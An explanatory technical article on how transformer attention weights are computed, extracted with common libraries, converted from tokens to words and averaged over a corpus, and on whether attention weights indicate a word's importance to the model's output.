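# Average attention per word and per head in a transformer, and whether attention shows importance

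## What an attention weight is and what "importance" could mean

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation and built it around attention, an operation that combines information from different places in a text. Units called attention heads perform this operation. For every word in a text, a head computes a set of weights between 0 and 1 over the words it can draw on. Anyone with access to the model can record those weights over a large body of text and average them to get an average attention matrix for each head, with words as rows and columns. A large entry means that the head, on average, gives the column's word a lot of weight when it processes the row's word. Most of the argument about attention is over whether a large entry also means that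 the model relied on the column's word for its output.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units the model reads. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer ones may take several. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges units that often appear next to each other, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The more recent Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that its English tokens average 4.35 bytes, a little over four characters.

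The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer, 5,120 in Qwen3.8-27B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention heads move information between tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the original plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Some newer models use a weighted sum instead, a design that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes under the name Attention Residuals.

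Heads in earlier layers add information from other tokens to the vector at the position of "dog", so the vector soon holds much more than the word "dog". An attention weight on that position in layer 20 therefore applies to everything the vector holds by then.

The number of heads varies a lot. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that many attention studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads. The base version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has the same number. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152. (Its heads share keys and values in groups of four, but each computes its own attention weights.)

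In some of the newest models, many layers produce no such weights. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model from November 2026, use a substitute that needs less computation, and that the other 24 let each token attend to at most 2,048 positions. Such a model's attention matrices cover only part of the information passed between tokens.

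### How one head computes its output

A head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values contain the information that the head copies.

Call the token that the head is updating the query token, $i$, and a token it can draw on the key token, $j$. The head scores the pair by taking the dot product of query and key (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key vector:

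$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps scores from getting too large. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores further from zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradients too small for the model to learn well.

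Next comes the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model that predicts text from left to right must not use tokens it hasn't predicted yet, so it sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. Each token therefore attends only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT has no such mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

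The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and applies an output matrix $W_O$. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head performs two independent operations. The attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. An attention map, the table of one head's weights on one text, shows only where the information comes from, not what it contains.

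Small numbers make this concrete. Take the text "The dog barked", with one token per word, and a head with $d_k = 4$, so that the divisor is 2. Let the query vector of "barked" be (2, 0, 1, 1), and let the key vectors be (1, 0, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 1) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "barked". The dot products are 2, 4 and 0, and the scores are 1, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, the bottom row of this map:

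| Query token | The | dog | barked | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 | 1 |
| barked | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1 |
| **Column total** | 1.514 | 1.396 | 0.090 | 3 |

The middle row assumes scores of 0 and 1. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the weighted sum for "barked" is (0.335, 1.420), which comes mostly from the value vector of "dog".

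The softmax makes every row sum to 1. The columns have no such constraint, and here the mask tends to make their totals larger for early tokens. "The" can receive weight from three query tokens, while "barked" can receive it only from itself. Even a head that spread its attention evenly would give column totals of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. A large column total can therefore reflect a token's early position rather than anything about the word.

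The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so each one depends on the scores of the other tokens. If another early token with the same score as "dog" is added, the weight on "dog" falls from 0.665 to 0.40, although its own match with "barked" has not changed.

### Three meanings of "the model attends to this word"

Someone who sees the weight of 0.665 might report that the model attends to "dog" when it processes "barked". That sentence can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

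In the most modest sense, calling "dog" important means that it has a large coefficient in one head's sum for one query token. The attention map shows this directly. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) comes close to this sense when it states that weights can be viewed as governing how "important" each token is in producing the current token's next representation. It makes no claim about the model's final output, and that limit is easy to lose when others repeat the idea.

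A stronger reading is that "dog" supplies much of what the head adds to the residual stream. A token's contribution is its weight times its value vector, which may be large or small. If the value of "dog" were (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 2), "dog" would still have the largest weight of the three tokens but make the smallest contribution. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) compared four ways of ranking tokens in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens and measured how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weights gave the least reliable ranking of the four.

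In the strongest sense, "dog" is important if changing or removing it would change the model's prediction. A single forward pass cannot establish this, because it does not show what would happen with a different input. A large contribution from one head might have no effect on the prediction, for instance because another head supplies the same information or because later layers ignore it. Conversely, a token with almost no weight in one head may matter a great deal through another head, or through an intermediate token that already contains its information.

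Increasing the attention weight on a token may have little effect on a model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of GPT-2 and three other small models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions showed no effect in GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models, and seemed to get slightly worse in the larger LLaMA model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. However, the LLaMA results come from only two random seeds each, and they confirmed the rise in attention at a distance of 5 tokens, whereas the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

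Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors hold and not through the attention they receive. That goes a bit further than the data, because information at one position can reach another only through some head's attention, so these tokens need some attention to affect other positions. The experiment does show that more weight does not necessarily mean more effect. It changed the weights but left the words in place, which is different from removing a word. When Dangal and Shakya replaced these tokens with line breaks, the probability of the correct word fell on average.

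Researchers therefore need to test how well a large weight predicts a large contribution, or an effect on the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that early work mostly assumed this connection without stating it. They consider attention maps a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to check by intervening in the model.

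### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attention weights are numbers that the model computed, so reporting them needs no defence, but offering them as an explanation of the output does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the most dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

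Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. Similarly, how sensible an attention matrix looks is not evidence of what the model used, whether a head puts its weight on "excellent" in film reviews or on commas.

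Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the supposedly important words, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give results that vary between tasks and models.

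### What people want the averages for

An attention map describes one text, while the average attention matrix describes a head over a whole corpus. The matrix's rows and columns are word types (words as dictionary entries, not single occurrences). Different ways of taking the average give different numbers.

One use is to find out what a head does. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and reported that individual heads seemed to perform different tasks. Averages allow a more systematic search. Clark and colleagues averaged BERT's attention over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) added up GPT-2's attention by part of speech to see which heads focus on nouns or determiners,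 for example.

Averages can also be used to compare heads, with each other or across models. A single text can be a poor guide to how a head usually behaves. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) matches every head of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models to a set of nine shapes, using 20 passages. Heads of the "arrowhead" type kept their usual label on 96–99% of the passages, but the others did so on only 64–74%. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages the attention that each position receives and compares the results across 67 models and 850 documents.

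The weight claim is mostly enough for both of these purposes, provided that "what a head does" means where it takes its information from. Ranking words by importance requires much more. *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports* (2025) adds up the attention that each word receives in company reports and draws word clouds for low-, medium- and high-risk groups, with words sized by total attention. Because the sizes reflect totals, a word can appear large just because it occurs often. A reader who concludes that the largest words drove the risk scores is making a claim about effect, and the word cloud alone is not evidence for that.

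## Extracting attention weights and converting tokens to words

Building an average attention matrix starts with extracting individual attention maps and converting them from tokens to words. Mistakes here are easy to miss because a wrong setting or conversion rule often produces a plausible-looking matrix instead of an error message.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a corpus and a text length. Clark and colleagues gave BERT passages of at most 128 tokens, each taken from two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs. Length matters because each query token's weights sum to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each token 0.0078 in a text of 128 tokens and 0.00098 in a text of 1,024, so it is best to fix one length and report it. Texts over the limit can be cut, which keeps only their openings, or skipped, which removes long documents from the corpus.

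The next step is to tokenize each text and record which word each token belongs to. The safest way is to store the character positions where each token starts and ends, which many tokenizers can return. Word boundaries can come from spaces in the text or from a linguistic tool. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) used the program spaCy to find the subject, verb and object in 800 sentences, corrected its output by hand, and matched those words to BERT's tokens.

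The next step is to run the model on each text, with the model set to return its attention weights. A single pass over a finished text returns all of them. When the model generates text, the library returns a separate set of weights for each new token, so the result has a different shape. In the forum thread *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?*, a GPT-2 user who expected one item per layer was confused to get a nested structure.

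Finally, save the weights as an array with four dimensions: layers, heads, query tokens and key tokens. For $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, $n$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number, its size is

$$L \times H \times n^2 \times b \text{ bytes}$$

The 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B produce 1.21 billion weights for one text of 1,024 tokens, which take up 2.4 GB at two bytes each. A thousand such texts would fill 2.4 TB. A text four times as long needs 16 times the space, about 39 GB. BERT needs only 9.4 MB for a 128-token passage, at four bytes per weight. With a large model, it is usually better to convert each attention map to words, add it to running totals and then delete it, keeping a few complete maps for checking.

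### Switching the weights on

Most software for running language models does not produce attention weights by default. Basic attention stores the full matrix in memory, which slows the model down, as Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains for its widely used Transformers library. Faster methods such as FlashAttention split the work into blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory. They go through the keys one block at a time and keep only two running totals: the sum of the exponentials, and the sum of the value vectors multiplied by those exponentials. Dividing the second total by the first at the end gives the head's output.

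The output is the same as with the basic method, apart from rounding, but the program never holds the finished weights in memory. It can't compute a weight until it has the total over all keys, and by then it has discarded the scores from earlier blocks.

PyTorch, the software on which Transformers runs, at first had an option for its attention function to return the weights. The developers noted in *Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl* that this would be less efficient with FlashAttention, which does not store the weights. They removed the option in *Update SDPA API and make function Public*, so the function now returns only the output.

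Users of Transformers therefore need to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which selects the basic method, and call it with `output_attentions=True`. With only the second setting, older versions of the library switched to the basic method and showed a warning, according to documentation added in *Add support for sdpa*. Current code for PyTorch's built-in fast method shows a warning and returns no weights, so a script from an old tutorial may no longer get them.

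Some models override the user's choice of attention implementation. Qubitium reported in *HF modeling code forcing FA2* that the published code for Kimi-Linear used FlashAttention even when the user had selected "eager". In that case, one can save the queries and keys and compute the softmax separately, using the same scaling, position encoding and mask as the model.

The Transformers library also lets users supply their own attention function, which can record the weights as it computes them. Hugging Face warns that users must also register a matching mask function, or the library will pass no mask. Without a mask, a left-to-right model could attend to later tokens.

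Another common mistake, which Hugging Face describes, is writing a custom mask with 1 for "attend" and 0 for "ignore". The basic method adds the mask to the scores before the softmax, so the correct values are 0 for "attend" and minus infinity for "ignore". Adding 1 to a score multiplies its exponential by 2.72, and adding 0 leaves it unchanged. The wrong mask therefore gives the permitted tokens more weight but doesn't exclude the others.

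### Models without a full map

Even with the right settings, some recent models produce maps that differ from the standard kind, and some layers have no map to return.

Sharing keys and values between heads, as Qwen3-8B does, changes the attention array the least. OpenAI's gpt-oss has 64 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, according to Hugging Face's *GptOss*, and its array still has 64 maps per layer, one for each head.

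Sliding windows limit how far back a token can attend. The default window in gpt-oss is 128 tokens, so in a layer that uses it, the token at position 500 can attend only to positions 373 to 500. Earlier positions have a weight of 0 because they are outside the window, and including those zeros in an average makes it look as if the head could attend to distant words but gave them little weight. Some other models divide the text into fixed blocks instead. The first token of a block can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1, whatever the word is.

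Linear-attention layers have no softmax weights. MiniMax-Text-01, which Hugging Face's *MiniMax* (2025) covers, uses a variant called Lightning Attention, and most layers of the Kimi and Qwen models described earlier also use substitutes for full attention. In its simplest form, linear attention replaces $e^{q \cdot k}$ with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function. The layer can then add up the products of keys and values once, in a table of fixed size, and multiply each query by that table, without comparing tokens pair by pair. One could compute an implied weight for each pair afterwards, but in many designs these weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they shouldn't be averaged with softmax weights. In a model that mixes both kinds of layer, the layer numbers also need checking, since the fifth map in the output may not come from the fifth layer.

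Learned sink terms are the easiest of these designs to miss. Each head in gpt-oss has an extra learned score, $b$, which takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token in the text:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

In the earlier example of "barked", the exponentials for "The", "dog" and "barked" were 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00. If $b$ is 2, the denominator grows from 11.11 to 18.50, and the weights become 0.147, 0.399 and 0.054. They add up to 0.60, and the sink term accounts for the other 0.40. The maps the library returns have one column per token and none for the sink, so their rows sum to less than 1.

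Dividing each row by its total would make it sum to 1 again but lose information. A row that adds up to 0.05 comes from a head that gave the text almost no weight at that position, and after rescaling it would count as much as a row that adds up to 0.95. It is better to leave the weights unchanged and save the missing share in a separate column.

### The conversion from tokens to words

About 8% of the words in the data Clark and colleagues used for their grammar tests were split into multiple tokens. To get a map with one row and one column per word, they summed the attention weights *to* a split word's tokens and averaged the weights *from* them.

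As a formula, let $W_a$ be the set of tokens that make up word $a$, and $n_a$ the number of those tokens. The attention from word $a$ to word $b$ is

$$A_{ab} = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i \in W_a} \sum_{j \in W_b} \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention to a word and attention from a word need different treatment because the softmax makes each query token's weights over the key tokens sum to 1. If a query token's weights are 0.1 on "art" and 0.3 on "ist", its attention to "artist" is 0.4. But as query tokens, "art" and "ist" each have a row of weights that sums to 1, so adding their rows would make the total attention from "artist" 2.

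Clark and colleagues note that each word's attention still sums to 1. To prove it, add up row $a$ over all words $b$:

$$\sum_b A_{ab} = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i \in W_a} \sum_b \sum_{j \in W_b} \alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i \in W_a} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_a} \sum_{i \in W_a} 1 = 1$$

The second step replaces the sum over words, and over the tokens in each word, with one sum over all tokens. This is valid only if every token belongs to exactly one word. The third step relies on each token's row summing to 1. In a model with a sink term, the word's row sums to the average of its tokens' row totals rather than to 1.

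Suppose that a head in a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, gives these weights for "the artist painted":

| Query token | the | art | ist | painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| art | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| painted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding the columns for "art" and "ist" gives four rows of three numbers: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Averaging the two middle rows then gives the word map:

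| Query word | the | artist | painted | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| artist | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| painted | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |

The rule matters more in languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often. *Logion* (Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to a BERT model for premodern Greek. The model uses a tokenizer made for Modern Greek, which splits three words into five tokens in one of the paper's examples.

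### Other conventions

Several other rules look reasonable, and some of them lose part of the attention. Here is what they do to the same head:

| Rule | Row for "the" | Row for "artist" | Row for "painted" | Row totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to, average from | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Average both ways | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.75, 0.65 |
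| First piece only | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum both ways | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Sum to, last piece from | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 |

Liu and Wu apply the first-piece rule to BERT's vectors, so when the tokenizer splits "artist" into "art" and "ist", the vector of "art" represents the whole word. This is defensible for vectors, since an analysis that uses one vector per word has to derive it from the pieces somehow. But attention weights are shares of a total, so ignoring "ist" discards its share. In the example, the weight from "the" to "artist" falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 hides the loss without correcting it, since "artist" still gets only 0.14.

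Averaging the columns measures attention per piece, which may be a fairer way to compare long and short words. If the columns are summed instead, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives a two-piece word twice the weight of a one-piece word. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so rare words can look more prominent just because they have more pieces. Saving the number of pieces with each word makes it possible to check for this effect later.

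For models that read from left to right, there is good reason to take the row from the last piece, because only there can the model use the whole word. When it processes "art", it has no access to "ist", and the word could still be "artichoke". Averaging mixes attention from before and after the whole word is available. In the example, "art" gives "the" a weight of 0.5 and "ist" gives it 0.1, and the average of 0.3 describes neither. But the last-piece rule ignores the head's attention from earlier pieces, so the sum-to and average-from rule is the better default for a matrix meant to describe all of a head's attention.

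### Attention within a word

The diagonal of a word map pairs each word with itself. For a split word, the diagonal entry includes both attention from each piece to itself and attention from one piece to another. In the entry of 0.5 for "artist", 0.15 comes from pieces attending to themselves and 0.35 comes from "art" attending to "ist" and the reverse.

The effect can be large enough to misrepresent what a head does. Suppose a head always puts all of its weight on the previous token. A one-token word then attends only to the word before it, so its diagonal entry is 0. In a two-token word, the first token attends to the previous word and the second attends to the first, so the diagonal entry is 0.5. With three tokens it is 0.67. The head does the same thing every time, but in the matrix, longer words appear to attend more to themselves.

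Some heads seem to specialize in linking the pieces of a word. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 without running it on any text. They split the formula for attention scores into terms for the tokens and terms for their positions, and calculated each from the model's learned parameters. For the query token "iens", the token term in head 7 was highest for "sap" and "Al", out of the 50,257 in the vocabulary. Those two tokens come before "iens" in "sapiens" and "Aliens".

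They also tested whether high scores picked out pairs of tokens that often occur next to each other in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1, which mostly matches tokens with copies of themselves, scored 0.40.

However, head 7 does the same with names. For "Jackson", its highest scores were for "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In a word-level map, the link within "sapiens" appears on the diagonal and the link between "Jesse" and "Jackson" appears off it, although the head may be doing the same thing in both cases.

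The most informative way to handle this is to save the two parts of the diagonal separately. Another is to calculate the diagonal only from words that are a single token, but this leaves out most rare words. The simplest is to set the diagonal to 0 and rescale the rows, but this changes all the other entries. For example, the row for "artist" would go from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.6, 0, 0.4). Anyone who does this should say so, because the rescaled weights are not the ones the head computed.

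### Spaces, capitals, punctuation and padding

GPT-2's tokenizer includes the space before a word in the token, so "Michael" at the start of a text and "Michael" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens and would have separate rows in a matrix of raw tokens. Kamoda and colleagues list both among the five highest scores for "Jackson". The words "sapiens" and "Sapiens" also begin with different tokens because of the capital, and in other cases a capital can change where the tokenizer splits the word.

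The usual solution is to remove the spaces and convert to lower case when labelling the rows and columns. This should happen after the model has run, since changing the input text would change the attention weights. Converting to lower case also combines "May" with "may" and "US" with "us", so it may be better to keep the capitals for a corpus with many names.

If word boundaries come only from spaces, "painted" and "painted." become different word types. Giving each punctuation mark its own row and column avoids this, but some tokenizers have a single token for, say, a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. That token would belong to two units, and the proof above holds only if each token belongs to one. The easiest fix is to treat the two marks as one unit.

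The columns for BERT's special tokens, which mark the start of a text and the boundaries between its parts, should also stay in at this stage. These tokens can receive a large share of the attention, and deleting their columns leaves rows that sum to less than 1.

To process several texts at once, software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. The attention mask stops real tokens from attending to the padding, but the padding tokens still have their own rows of weights, which are meaningless. In the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user found that two versions of the transformers library gave different outputs for GPT-2, but only at the padded positions. Removing the padding rows and columns before averaging keeps such differences from affecting the averages.

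### Checks that catch errors

These checks take little time, and each catches mistakes that the others can miss.

- Confirm that the weights exist and that the array has the expected number of layers, heads and tokens. A fault in version 5 of Transformers meant that CLIP, a model for images and text, returned nothing when users requested its weights, until developers corrected it in Transformers' *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*. The library changes fast enough that the version number belongs in any write-up.

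- Add up every row, before and after the conversion to words. The totals should be 1, or at most 1 in a model with a sink term. Weights in the two-byte format bfloat16 can miss by up to about 0.4% through rounding. A larger gap points to lost tokens or a wrong conversion rule.

- In a left-to-right model, look at the weights above the diagonal, which should all be 0. Row totals can't reveal a missing mask, since the softmax makes each row sum to 1 with or without it.

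- Compare the model's predictions under the basic and the fast method. Small rounding differences are normal, and anything more suggests that one of them has the wrong mask. Developers added this test to the library with Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*. As the title indicates, the bug appeared in LLaMA models when someone asked for the weights, and the fix also covered several other models with the same code.

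- Run one text alone and again in a padded batch. The weights between real tokens should match up to rounding.

- Print a few dozen words next to their tokens, including some split words. If the word map is off by one position, every row still sums to 1 and every label is wrong.

- Put the four-token table for "the artist painted" through the conversion code and compare the result with the word map above.

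- Reproduce a published result with the whole procedure. The four previous-token heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT are in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and five heads that favour the next token just as strongly are in layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6. They measured this on tokens, so the comparison has to use the maps from before the conversion to words.

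## Averaging over a corpus: the formulas and what each one measures

A word map covers one text. Averaging the maps of many texts cell by cell doesn't work, because the third word of one text is rarely the third word of the next. In *How to get weights indicating importance of word of vocabulary in MultiheadAttention?*, a PyTorch forum user ran into this problem. The user wanted one row per vocabulary item, but the attention layer returned one row per position. The reply gave no formula.

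Sorting the weights by word instead of by position solves this. Each weight is added to the cell for its query word and key word, and dividing each cell's total by a count gives the average. The main decision is which count to use, since two sensible choices can rank the same words in opposite orders.

### One total and three averages

Take one head, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in a text. For word types $a$ and $b$, the running total is

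$$T(a,b) = \sum_{\text{texts}} \;\sum_{i:\, w_i = a} \;\sum_{j:\, w_j = b} A_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the word type at position $i$. If "ate" occurs 500 times in the corpus, $T(\text{ate}, \text{the})$ is all the attention that those 500 occurrences give to every "the" they can attend to.

Since totals favour common words, interpreting them takes two counts. Let $N(a,b)$ be the number of query-key pairs in which $a$ is the query and $b$ is a key available to it, and let $n(a)$ be the number of times $a$ occurs as a query. The pair mean $P$ and the mass per query $M$ are then

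$$P(a,b) = \frac{T(a,b)}{N(a,b)}, \qquad M(a,b) = \frac{T(a,b)}{n(a)}$$

The pair mean is the average attention from a single "ate" to a single "the". The mass per query is the average total attention from a single "ate" to all the "the"s available to it.

Each row of $M$ sums to 1:

$$\sum_b M(a,b) = \frac{1}{n(a)} \sum_{i:\, w_i = a} \sum_j A_{ij} = \frac{1}{n(a)} \sum_{i:\, w_i = a} 1 = 1$$

This relies on each row of the word maps summing to 1, so it fails if the model has a learned sink term or if someone has deleted a column. Rows of pair means have no fixed sum, so they can't be read as percentages.

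A simple identity links the two averages:

$$M(a,b) = P(a,b) \times \frac{N(a,b)}{n(a)}$$

The last factor is the average number of $b$'s available to an $a$. A word can therefore have a large mass per query because each occurrence gets a lot of attention, or just because there are many occurrences.

The third average ignores which word is attending. The share of all attention that $b$ receives is

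$$S(b) = \frac{\sum_a T(a,b)}{\sum_{a}\sum_{b'} T(a,b')} = \sum_a \frac{n(a)}{n}\, M(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the total number of query words. The second form, which again needs rows that sum to 1, makes the share an average of the masses per query in which common query words count for more. If a head gives "excellent" a large share, most of that attention could be coming from commas.

| Measure | Divide the total by | Question it answers |
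|---|---|---|
| Pair mean | Pairs of $a$ and $b$ | When $a$ can attend to a $b$, how much weight does that one $b$ get? |
| Mass per query | Occurrences of $a$ | How does $a$ divide its attention between word types? |
| Share | All attention from the head | How much of the head's attention goes to $b$, whatever the query? |

Recent work uses all these kinds of measure, often with little explanation of the choice. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) computes the average attention mass that each head of a protein model gives to each amino acid, the protein equivalent of a word type. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that lists a head's top query and key tokens by "mean attention", which could refer to more than one of the formulas above. A published ranking of this kind should state its denominator.

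### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose "ate" occurs twice as a query, first in "The food the man gave the cat the dog ate" and then in "The food the dog ate". In the first text, it gives each of the four occurrences of "the" a weight of 0.1 and "cat" a weight of 0.3. In the second, which has no "cat", it gives each of the two occurrences of "the" a weight of 0.2. The rest of the attention in each text goes to other words.

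| Key word | Total | Pairs | Pair mean | Queries | Mass per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 6 | 0.133 | 2 | 0.40 |
| cat | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 2 | 0.15 |

The pair mean is more than twice as high for "cat" as for "the", while mass per query is more than twice as high for "the". Both results are correct because the pair mean measures the average attention to a single occurrence of a word, and mass per query measures the total attention from "ate" to all occurrences of that word.

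The second text lowers the mass per query for "cat" even though it doesn't contain the word. Counting only the queries that can attend to each word gives 0.4 for "the" and 0.3 for "cat". *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) does something similar when it computes the share of attention on strongly emotional words using only texts that contain at least one. One head gave 24% of its attention to very negative words, compared with about 15% in the other heads. These percentages would be lower if computed over all texts. Restricting the average this way is reasonable, but the rows no longer sum to 1 because each cell uses a different set of queries.

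The same kind of disagreement occurs in real models. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in models that take images as well as text. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens received 54.4% of the attention to the input in total, but each text token received on average about 33 times as much as each image token. Someone could use the total to report that the model attends mostly to the image, or the average per token to report that it attends mostly to the text.

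They also repeated the non-text part of the input, which added no information. In the last two layers of GraphGPT-7B, a model that reads graphs, a text token received 0.20 times as much attention as a graph token. Repeating the graph tokens 10 times raised this ratio to 1.35. Averages per token thus depend on how many tokens the content takes up.

### A one-pass algorithm

One pass over the corpus is enough to compute all the averages. The version below also processes a made-up head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens. The next part uses this head as a baseline. All tables start at 0.

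```
for each text in the corpus:
    w    = word type at each position
    maps = word maps of all heads
    maps["uniform"] = word map of a head with equal weights

    for each query position i:
        a = w[i]
        n[a] += 1
        for each key position j available to i:
            b = w[j]
            N[a, b] += 1
            for each head h in maps:
                T[h, a, b] += maps[h][i, j]

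pair_mean[h, a, b]      = T[h, a, b] / N[a, b]
mass_per_query[h, a, b] = T[h, a, b] / n[a]
share[h, b]             = (sum of T[h, ., b]) / (sum of T[h, ., .])
ratio[h, a, b]          = T[h, a, b] / T["uniform", a, b]
```

The counts $n$ and $N$ depend only on the texts and the mask, so heads with the same mask can share them. The made-up uniform head should start as a token map and go through the same conversion to words as the real heads, so that split words and missing columns affect both in the same way. Layers with a sliding window need their own counts and their own uniform head.

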